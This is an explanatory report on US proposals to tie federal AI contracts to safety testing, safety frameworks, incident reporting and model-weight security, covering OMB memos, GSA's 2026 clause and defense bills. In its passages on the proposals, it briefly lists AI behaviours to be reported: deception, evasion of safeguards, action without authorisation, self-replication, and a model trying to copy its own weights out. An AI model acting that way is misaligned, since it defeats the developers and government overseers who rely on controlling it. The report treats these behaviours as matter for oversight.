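# Proposals to make federal AI contracts conditional on safety testing and frameworks

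## What is a safety condition on a federal AI contract?

The United States government buys artificial intelligence from private companies, including developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety condition on such a purchase is a requirement or preference that aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from the model or from the way its developer handles it. An agency might buy only from developers that let government testers examine a model before release, or require the seller to report dangerous failures throughout the contract. A law would bind every developer, but a company that dislikes a contract condition can decline the business, although this is harder for a company that depends on federal sales.

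Federal purchasing runs mainly on the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which agencies supplement with their own rules. The council that maintains the FAR is rewriting it, and since 2025 has posted replacement text for each part. Virtually all agencies have adopted that text through class deviations, which are authorised departures from the rules for a whole group of contracts. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, has told its staff to follow the new Part 9 instead of the codified one. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, counted eight of 12 formal rulemakings under way by September 2026, with no date for final rules. The rules agencies follow can therefore change well before formal rulemaking ends, and a safety condition could be introduced the same way.

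### How an agency buys an AI system

In a hypothetical purchase, a federal agency pays $20 million, with options to renew, for an AI assistant that helps its staff search case files and draft letters. The assistant runs on a frontier model, but a cloud reseller makes the offer and signs the contract, and the agency never deals with the company that trained the model.

The agency starts by working out what it needs. Under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, it convenes a team that might include acquisition, security, privacy and legal staff to list the likely risks. The agency also makes a first judgment about whether the system will have "high-impact" uses, such as serving as the main basis for decisions about someone's benefits or safety. It then researches the market and, where practicable,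 tests products in conditions close to those of actual use.

The agency then chooses a purchasing route, which affects how much it can ask for. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 12, which covers commercial products, directs agencies first to existing government-wide contracts that meet their needs. If none does, a purchase above $9 million, such as the $20 million assistant, goes through more formal procedures, preferably a request for proposals under Part 15. Part 12 still applies to that purchase and takes precedence where the two parts conflict. By default, the government takes the seller's customary software licence and generally may not demand technical information about the software that the seller does not customarily give the public. An agency that wanted a developer's unpublished test results would therefore be asking for more than the default terms provide.

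In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, compares the ways agencies can contract for AI. An agency that orders from GSA's schedule gets the terms GSA negotiated and has little power to change them. Among FAR procedures, Part 15 gives agencies the most freedom to tailor terms, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI. Other transaction agreements, which are binding federal agreements often used for prototypes, are exempt from most acquisition rules and contain whatever terms the two sides negotiate.

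For the invented assistant, the agency now issues a solicitation, the document that invites proposals. The solicitation must state every factor that will affect the award and how much each one matters. The codified rules in *Subpart 15.3* (2026) also require it to state whether the non-price factors, taken together, count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. Evaluators may judge proposals only on the stated factors. These duties come from statutes, and GSA lists the evaluation-factor statutes among those that the rewritten Part 15 retains. An agency that leaves safety out of the solicitation therefore cannot later favor a proposal for being safer.

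The contracting officer, who has the authority to sign, change and end the contract, normally also chooses the winner, but the agency head can appoint someone else to do so. A team evaluates the proposals, and the Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to test the offered systems "to the greatest extent practicable", but the official who chooses the winner must exercise their own judgment. If the agency negotiates before choosing, the contracting officer decides which bidders remain in the competition and may let them revise their offers.

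The last check before award is the responsibility determination, in which the contracting officer decides whether the company is able and fit to perform. The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* describes responsibility as an attribute of the contractor, while price and qualifications are attributes of the offer. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 9, the company must show, among other things, adequate finances, a satisfactory record of performance and integrity, and the necessary operational controls and technical skills. The officer's signature on the contract counts as the finding, so a company can pass without a separate written decision. In the invented purchase, the company under review is the reseller. Prime contractors generally determine whether their own subcontractors are responsible, although the officer may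 examine a subcontractor directly when that serves the government's interest.

After award, an agency official must authorise the system before it goes into operation, and the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate it regularly, perhaps every quarter. The agency can also seek new conditions at renewal. It cannot rewrite an option on its own, but it can decline to renew unless the seller accepts a new term. The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memo covered new solicitations and any option to extend an existing contract that an agency exercised more than 180 days after the memo was issued.

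### Three forms a condition can take

The same safety condition can enter this process in different forms, with different consequences for a company that does not meet it. As an eligibility condition, it bars such a company from receiving the contract, however good or cheap its product. As an evaluation factor, it improves the scores of bidders that meet it, but a bidder with weak safety practices can still win on price or quality. As a performance clause, it binds the contractor after award, and a contractor that breaches it may have to correct the problem, lose payment or have the contract terminated. Agencies often rely on a certification, the contractor's formal statement that it meets a requirement, because they lack the time and expertise to check every claim themselves.

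An agency can combine these forms, as the Department of Energy has done in its 2026 rules on "unbiased AI", which concern the political neutrality of AI systems rather than severe risks. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the department treats compliance as material to both eligibility for award and payment, and that it directs contracting officers to add a clause to applicable contracts and to warn that noncompliance may end them.

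The effect of an evaluation factor depends on how the agency picks the winner. The *Contracting Cone*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, names two approaches. In a tradeoff, the agency may pay more for a better proposal, so extra credit for safety can change the result. If the agency instead chooses the lowest-priced proposal that is technically acceptable, bidders gain no advantage from exceeding the minimum, and only a pass-or-fail safety requirement would have any effect.

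Even so, Tillipman argues that a scoring advantage is often more powerful than a minimum requirement at first, because it changes companies' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. She calls the scoring advantage a discriminator and the minimum a floor, and warns that "today's discriminator can become tomorrow's floor". Suppose the agency buying the assistant gives extra credit for models that government testers have examined. Bidders for the $20 million contract will look for examined models, and developers that want to be in those bids will volunteer for testing. Once most serious bidders qualify, turning the preference into a minimum excludes few of them and meets little resistance.

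Tillipman's evidence comes from two cybersecurity programmes. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use, began as guidance, quickly became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and later gained a basis in statute. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon applies to its contractors, traces back to a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract requirement. The two cases show that this progression happens, but not that it is quick or certain. Industry pushback narrowed CMMC and slowed its rollout for years. Tillipman acknowledges that cloud security and contractor cybersecurity differ from assessing frontier models. The difference matters because a buyer can check a security control against a list more easily than it can establish how dangerous a model is.

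### The developer, the model and the use

Conditions also differ in what they govern. A rule can apply to the company that trains AI systems, to a particular model, or to what someone does with it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares these options for regulation in general and favours targeting the company. The same distinctions apply to contracts.

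A use condition on the hypothetical assistant might forbid staff from letting it decide a claim without human review. This protects the agency and the people whose cases it handles, but it doesn't stop someone else from using the same model through another service to plan a cyberattack.

A model condition reaches further because if the developer fixes a weakness in order to sell to the agency, every customer of that model may benefit, unless the developer maintains a separate government version. But it is difficult to decide which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold yet could outperform many frontier models at coding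 and mathematics. This problem is less severe in a single purchase, where the agency can name the product, than in a government-wide clause, which has to define the covered models in advance. Even in a single purchase, though, test results can become outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a system's capabilities depend partly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. The reseller can change either of these, or substitute a newer model, after the agency has received its test results.

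A developer condition applies to how the company behaves across its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify the companies to cover by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, and would have rules address company-wide activities such as guarding algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders. This type of condition could affect safety outside government the most, because a developer that secures its research systems to win federal sales also protects models that no agency has bought. But it is less closely connected to the purchase. An agency that wants help writing letters would have to judge how the developer handles unreleased models. Whether the president can demand that much without a new statute is a separate legal question.

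### Five conditions, applied to one purchase

The proposals centre on five conditions. Two concern pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release or use. A testing-access condition requires only that the developer open the model to testers, most likely at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that examines frontier models under voluntary agreements. A passing condition also requires an acceptable result. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for both a completed evaluation and a "greenlight for release". The Miami Herald reported that the proposal would require companies to pass a review to be eligible for contracts.

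Requiring a developer to pass a safety test demands much more than requiring it to take one. A developer can hand over a model now, and testers can learn from it even if they disagree about what the results mean. Setting a pass mark requires agreement on what to measure and how much danger is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one blueprint for federal AI rules, objects that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and its "procurement gate" rely on methods that do not yet exist. If that is right, an agency that imposed a pass mark today would exclude companies based on a measurement it could not defend well.

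The remaining conditions mostly concern the developer. In a published safety framework, a company sets out the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds that trigger action and the protections it will then apply. Incident reporting requires a company to tell the government about serious failures, such as a model helping an attacker or escaping its restrictions. Weight security protects the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Weight security has no purpose for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

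The table gives invented terms for the $20 million assistant.

| Condition | Eligibility condition | Evaluation factor | Performance clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing access | The agency considers only models that government testers have examined | Early access for testers raises the technical rating | Testers see each major new version before the assistant adopts it |
| Passing a test | The model must stay below a set level of dangerous capability | Stronger safeguards in testing earn a higher rating | The reseller restores the old version if a new one fails |
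| Published framework | The developer must have a framework that covers listed risks | Evaluators credit specific thresholds and commitments | The developer follows the framework and gives notice of changes |
| Incident reporting | Bidders must disclose recent serious incidents | A record of prompt reporting counts in the bidder's favour | The reseller reports new incidents within a fixed number of days |
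| Weight security | The developer must certify that it meets a named standard | Protection above the minimum earns credit | Outside auditors check the protections each year |

Some of these terms resemble what agencies can already do. The Office of Management and Budget encourages them to require a return to the previous version of an AI system when a new one misses performance standards. Under the rewritten Part 12, they are also to use information about past performance from both inside and outside government, so an incident at a bank could count against a bid by the bank's reseller.

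The reseller, however, can do very little on its own to meet the requirements in the table. It did not train the model, does not write the safety framework and may never hold the weights. It can promise the agency testing access or weight security only if the developer has promised it the same. Many proposals therefore depend on flow-down, a requirement that the main contractor include a given term in its agreements with suppliers.

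## What do federal AI purchasing rules require today?

Most federal rules specific to AI purchases are memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They bind agencies, not sellers, so a company has to meet a requirement only if an agency writes it into a contract. In 2024, OMB told agencies to obtain safety-testing documents from the sellers of some general-purpose AI. It dropped that requirement in April 2025, and the main rules since then, from OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), deal mostly with political neutrality and protecting government data.

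### The 2024 rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed OMB to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance on how agencies use AI. Congress had already asked for this in the Advancing American AI Act, so the contract guidance also had a basis in statute.

The guidance on use came first. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, defined two categories of AI. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect things like human life or critical infrastructure. Rights-impacting AI served as a principal basis for decisions about, for example, someone's benefits or job. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to apply minimum practices to both categories or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. These practices included assessing the AI's likely impact,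 testing it in realistic conditions, having someone outside the project review the results, and continuing to monitor it.

All of this concerned the agency's own use of a system. A separate, non-binding passage covered the models themselves. It encouraged agencies to require "adequate testing and safeguards" in contracts for generative AI, particularly for "dual-use foundation models", the executive order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. It also encouraged them to require test results, including results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

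Six months later, the encouragement became a requirement for one type of purchase. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), or M-24-18, set terms for "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, meaning general-purpose tools for staff in more than one part of an agency or across several agencies. Contracts had to require the seller to document its tests before and after deployment, any red-teaming results, including third parties' results, and the steps it took to fix any problems found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the technical basis for the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. Each agency decided which risks to cover, and OMB encouraged agencies to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Results from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor,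 could count towards the requirement.

These terms would have covered the $20 million assistant if the agency had bought it as a general tool for several offices, but probably not if it had bought it only to search case files. The seller would not have had to pass any test and could have met the documentation requirement by reporting poor results, although agencies also had to compare the safety of competing products before choosing one.

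M-24-18 also required agencies, as far as practicable, to include terms in contracts for safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI that made sellers disclose serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours, or within another period suited to the severity. Each agency defined what counted as serious. The memo's examples were loss of life and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

For most purchases, the documentation terms applied only to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. OMB rescinded the memorandum 11 days later, so there is little evidence on whether frontier developers would have handed over the documents or whether agencies could have used them.

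### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so the 2024 memoranda on using and buying AI stayed in place until OMB replaced them on 3 April. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced the memorandum on use, and M-25-22 replaced the one on buying. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, and blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

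| Duty | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of risky use | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | High-impact AI | Merged and renamed |
| Agency testing before use | Required for both categories | Required for high-impact AI, with an exemption for limited pilots | Kept, with a new exemption |
| Impact assessment and independent review | Two separate duties | The review forms part of the assessment | Kept and merged |
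| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible | Loosened |
| Protections for people affected by decisions | Notice, appeals, opt-outs and checks for discrimination | Appeals, with some attention to civil rights in assessments and monitoring | Partly dropped |
| Waivers of the minimum practices | Written finding by the agency's chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a public summary | The same | Kept |
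| Contract terms that let the agency test and monitor | Required for both categories | Required in AI contracts generally, where applicable | Kept and widened |
| Agency disclosure of test results | Contracts could not forbid it | Contracts cannot forbid disclosure inside government | Narrowed |
| Seller's documents on testing and red-teaming | Required for enterprise-wide generative AI | No counterpart | Dropped |
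| Reports of serious AI incidents within 72 hours | Required where practicable for both categories | No counterpart | Dropped |
| Labels on AI-generated media and measures against harmful output | Required for enterprise-wide generative AI | No counterpart | Dropped |

Brookings sees the 2025 memoranda as a sign of continuity, which is largely right about an agency's duties as a user of AI. An agency must still test a high-impact system before relying on it and stop using one that fails the minimum practices, and it can waive those practices on the same grounds as before. OMB also extended the contract terms on testing and monitoring beyond the highest-risk uses. But it removed other duties, including the ones closest to current proposals for frontier AI: those that dealt with what a model could do regardless of who used it, and that required sellers to report serious failures.

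The remaining tests have a narrower purpose. Under OMB's 2025 guidance on use, an agency prepares tests that reflect the outcomes it expects in practice. If it cannot examine the model directly, it can query the service and study the answers, or give the seller test data and collect the results. A test of the assistant might show whether it summarises case files accurately, but would not normally show whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, because caseworkers are not expected to use it for that.

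An agency can still request red-teaming results. Under M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget also requires contracts to set out the seller's procedures for examining, testing and validating the system. But the office no longer instructs agencies to obtain red-teaming results every time they buy a general-purpose model for wide use, and it no longer lists severe risks that the documents might cover.

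### The "unbiased AI" rules

OMB soon added a different condition, based on Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed in July 2025. The order set two principles for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not slant its answers towards an ideology. Under this principle, developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

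*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned these principles into purchasing rules. Every new solicitation or order for a large language model must include contract requirements on the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these requirements to existing contracts before exercising an option to extend. The memorandum, M-26-04, expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

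It also brought back a modest documentation duty. Agencies must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased outputs, and a model, system or data card (a developer's summary of its product). Vought notes that such cards often describe the risks the developer has identified, its mitigations and its test scores. An agency may therefore learn something about dangerous capabilities from a frontier developer's card, but the developer decides how much to include. If the agency wants more, it should focus its requests on matters directly relevant to the two principles, such as system prompts or tests for political bias, so a contracting officer has little support for demanding bioweapons test results.

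The enforcement terms are firmer. Agencies should state that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that the memorandum lets sellers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The text supports much of this objection, since the bias results that an agency may request come from the seller's own tests, and agencies must amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

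In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* put the policy into a contract clause that binds subcontractors at every tier. The accompanying letter to contracting officers took effect the day the department issued it. The department took only five months to turn OMB's memorandum into a clause on which award and payment depend. It could add a safety condition through the same kind of clause if it had the legal authority.

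The letter also covers much more than neutrality. Before the department awards a contract for high-impact AI, its chief AI officer must agree in writing and its cybersecurity officials must approve. Solicitations should set minimum levels of accuracy and include criteria for judging how well bidders reduce risk. AI systems must have validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities and robustness before they go into operation. Later monitoring includes disclosure of material updates to the model.

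This comes closer to a testing condition than anything OMB now requires of sellers. But the test takes place before the department starts using a system, which may be long after the developer released the model. The Department of Energy also left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. It said the policy would be difficult to apply to basic and applied research, and promised further guidance.

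### GSA's clause, from March to October 2026

Unlike the Energy Department's clause, which covers one department, GSA's could apply to every agency that orders from its schedule. GSA published a first draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to insert it in all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) counted six core obligations, the first of which was to disclose any AI system that a contractor used for the work. The law firm warned that the clause could apply to existing schedule contracts as well as new ones.

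Contractors objected strongly to the draft clause, and some critics said it would weaken developers' own safeguards. GSA had planned to add the clause in Refresh 31, one of the periodic updates to its schedule contracts. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the agency put off a decision until Refresh 32 and extended the comment period to 3 April.

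A second draft followed on 17 June with a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions to industry. The new draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause.

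The trade groups wanted further changes. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence for the government and its risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but asked GSA to clarify the scope, phase in the requirements and reduce the compliance burden. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that account for a large share of sales through GSA contracts, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) on the same day in August.

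Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) noted in July that GSA had left open whether it would use a class deviation, formal rulemaking or both. GSA chose to issue a deviation first. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the deviation took effect on 19 October 2026, but that contracting officers could use it before then and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

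### What the final clause lets the government do

The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, bias, truthfulness and any other factor it chooses. In the hypothetical purchase, the agency could use this right to check whether the assistant still refuses to help plan a cyberattack. But the agency does not have to run these assessments, and the right covers a product the agency is already buying.

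If a model does poorly in an assessment, the government can suspend its use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor satisfactorily addressed the performance problems, so the final version gives GSA more power on this point than it had proposed.

The contractor must also give notice within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the outputs worse or less truthful. This is the term in the clause closest to the proposals on frontier safety, because it requires the contractor to tell the customer about weaker safeguards. M-25-22 only asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new features. The duty falls on the contractor, and a reseller can report only the changes it knows about. The notice also appears to come after the change, in which case the agency could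 suspend use but could not block the new version in advance.

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes another deadline, which gives the contractor 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. OMB's 2024 incident rule, which it dropped in 2025, set the same deadline but covered serious harm or malfunction, whether or not anyone had broken the contract. Under GSA's clause, a contractor would have to report that it had mishandled government data, but it might not have to report that the model behind the assistant had helped a criminal attack a hospital, because the attack need not involve any breach of the clause.

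If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, or $5 million on a $20 million order. Losing the business would usually matter more to a large developer than paying these costs.

### What industry changed, and what is missing

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and its largest changes were to the clause's scope. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. Contractors' internal tools are exempt unless the contractor delivers them to the government, gives the government access to them or is told otherwise by the contracting officer. This removes much of the disclosure duty that came first in the March draft. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA now requires contractors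 to pass terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

GSA also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles", along with its ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. Agencies must still follow M-26-04, so those that use GSA's clause may need to add their own neutrality terms.

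Some edits favoured contractors, but others made the clause stricter. Will reports that contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required due diligence. The clause also expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, and Wiley notes that it overrides conflicting commercial terms of service.

Neither Will nor Wiley reports any duty to submit a model for testing before deployment or to publish a safety framework. Either duty would be out of place in a clause that GSA had designed around the handling of government data since June. OMB's current memoranda do not impose either duty on developers. A company that has never let CAISI examine its models or published a safety framework can therefore satisfy the AI-specific terms that OMB requires in agency contracts.

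GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts through Refresh 34 on 6 November 2026, after a webinar for contractors on 26 October. Formal rulemaking is to follow, with another round of public comment, but GSA has given no dates. Until then the clause remains agency policy, and GSA can rescind it. GSA can also revise it and let contracting staff use the new wording immediately, as its *RGO-2026-01* (2026) shows for its class deviations generally.

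## What conditions have been proposed, and by whom?

An advocacy group and members of Congress have made the main proposals to go beyond OMB's and GSA's current terms. The advocacy group wants to deny contracts to developers whose models fail a government review, while members of Congress have mostly asked for less. Most of the texts now before Congress would let a company keep selling AI to the Defense Department as long as it told the department how it protects its models and what has gone wrong with them.

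### A government review as the price of a contract

On 11 May 2026, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to President Trump to welcome reported plans to screen frontier models before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had increased the risks because it could make complex cyberattacks quicker and easier, and Carson argued that the country could no longer rely on voluntary oversight led by developers.

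The review would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for training frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Carson would combine affiliated companies' figures so that a developer could not avoid review by moving its training into a subsidiary. He cites Ball and Ramakrishnan in support of targeting companies instead of models. He presents the thresholds as a way to spare small companies, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

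Evaluators would test at least whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggests that the administration also consider other dangers, including deceptive behaviour, self-replication and automated AI research. CAISI would develop the test methods and at least advise on the reviews. Carson does not say which official would give the "greenlight" or how much danger would justify withholding it.

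It is also unclear what a developer would lose by failing. Godoy's Reuters report, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, treats the company as ineligible, but the letter's phrase "conditioning federal contracts" could mean either that a developer loses all federal business when one model fails or that agencies cannot buy the failed model. On the narrower reading, a developer whose newest model failed could keep selling last year's model, and the agency with the $20 million assistant might notice no change. The broader reading would put far more pressure on the developer, but it could also cut agencies off from older models that had caused no trouble. For a purchase through a reseller, the condition would work only if it applied to the model.

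Carson chose contracts as one of several tools the administration could use immediately. He also wants developers to report on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, and asks Congress to create a permanent enforcement office that could impose civil penalties. He argues that developers should report serious incidents whether or not they have released the model involved, because unauthorised users gained access to Mythos.

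The letter gives unusual attention to the risk that officials might misuse a review. Carson suggests that reviewers step aside when their agency is suing a developer or is in a contract dispute with it. The Pentagon, for example, had been in open conflict with Anthropic since early 2026 over limits on military uses of the company's Claude models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Carson also proposes audits by the Government Accountability Office and a public catalogue of test methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

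Americans for Responsible Innovation followed the letter with a blueprint in August 2026, which also deals with safety frameworks.

### Bills from 2023 and 2024

Earlier proposals focused on how agencies manage the risks of the AI they use. The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced in November 2023, would have required agencies to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It would also have had procurement officials write contract terms requiring suppliers to follow the framework. The PREPARED for AI Act, which Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced in June 2024, would have made agencies sort their uses of AI by risk and include terms on matters such as privacy and incident reporting in their AI contracts.

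Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. A statute would have been harder to undo than OMB's 2024 incident-reporting terms.

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the related argument that federal acquisition rules should be used to make AI risk management binding. None of these texts would have barred an agency from buying a model on the grounds that government testers thought it too dangerous to release.

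### Disclosure by the Pentagon's large AI contractors

Of these proposals, Section 1634 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate version of the annual defense authorization bill, would regulate the developer's own affairs most extensively. It would apply to a contractor that holds or seeks Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if the contractor and its affiliates have together spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or the contractor is using a model from a developer that has spent that much.

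This second route can cover resellers. If the Defense Department bought the $20 million assistant, the reseller would be covered once its other AI contracts with the department brought the total to $100 million, even if it had never trained a model. A developer that had spent less than $1 billion would not be covered, however much AI it sold to the department. The $100 million threshold is close to the size of real deals. Vincent reports that the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. But the section does not specify whether a contract's value means its ceiling or the amount the department orders.

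A covered contractor would have to tell the department how it vets staff, who can access its model weights, and how it guards against theft and sabotage. It would also have to report known or suspected security incidents, the military and security-related capabilities of its most powerful models, and worrying behaviour such as deception, evasion of safeguards or action without authorisation. The secretary of defense could require a reseller to obtain this information from the developer. If the developer refused, the reseller might have to find another model, in which case the disclosure requirement would effectively bar the developer's model.

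The contractor would submit all this with its bid and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. If it learned of an acute national security risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the secretary. The secretary would pass the notice to the contracting officer and several cyber and AI offices, and inform the armed services committees within seven days. Unlike the reporting requirement in GSA's clause, this one would apply even if the contractor had broken no rule.

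It is much less clear what the department would do with the information. Section 1634 contains no minimum security level, audit requirement or penalty. It directs the secretary to issue guidance on insider threats, but expressly makes following it optional for contractors. A contractor could therefore comply while disclosing that it barely vets the staff who handle its model weights. The contracting officer might consider the disclosures in the responsibility determination, and the department could score them if it announced this in the solicitation, but the section requires neither.

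Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a different version two weeks before the committee reported its bill. Section 5 of the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would put a reporting duty directly into contracts of any value with companies that develop or provide a frontier model for the department. But a model would count as "frontier" only if the secretary designated it for its importance to national security, so the duty would apply to no one if the secretary designated no models.

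Gillibrand's list of incidents is more specific about AI than Section 1634's. It includes a model trying to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, and previously undisclosed abilities related to biological weapons or to automated research on more powerful AI, when these pose a significant risk to national security or the department. The contractor would have to report theft of weights, foreign attempts to steal secrets, supply-chain compromises and tampering with training data within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days. The duty covers the models a contractor develops as well as those it provides, so a developer would have to report the theft of an unreleased model that the department had never used.

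The same bill would also restrict the department's own use of AI. Before the department used AI for purposes such as lethal targeting or offensive cyber operations, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the application had completed realistic testing and a legal review. The approval would cover a single application, so a developer could not fail it as a company.

In October 2026, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to Vincent, it would give the secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Defense Department AI deals of $100 million or more, subject to further conditions. It has the same 90-day certification and voluntary guidance as Section 1634. It also adds the two deadlines from Gillibrand's June bill, which are 72 hours for incidents such as stolen weights and seven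 days for material vulnerabilities or worrying conduct.

The two sponsors want the information for somewhat different reasons. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails. Banks emphasised theft by foreign adversaries, and in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* he singled out Chinese nationals working at American AI companies. This helps explain why the text has far more detail on access to weights than on what a model should be unable to do. Supporting a disclosure rule doesn't require the senators to agree on when a model is too dangerous to buy.

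### The House texts and the one outright ban

The House proposals would require less of contractors. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats, in wording close to the Senate's but without the reporting duty. Because the guidance would not be binding, Jackson could define the companies it covers broadly, with no threshold for contract value or research spending.

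A House subcommittee draft, described in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL*, would create a Defense Department programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, found it unclear who would have to report. The draft would also require the department to set up a process for protected disclosures by service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. An engineer at a developer that supplied the department through two other companies might be able to raise a concern directly, which no other proposal here provides for.

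This gap between the chambers fits a wider pattern in the House bill, whose most pro-industry provisions, according to War on the Rocks, are on acquisition policy and contracting.

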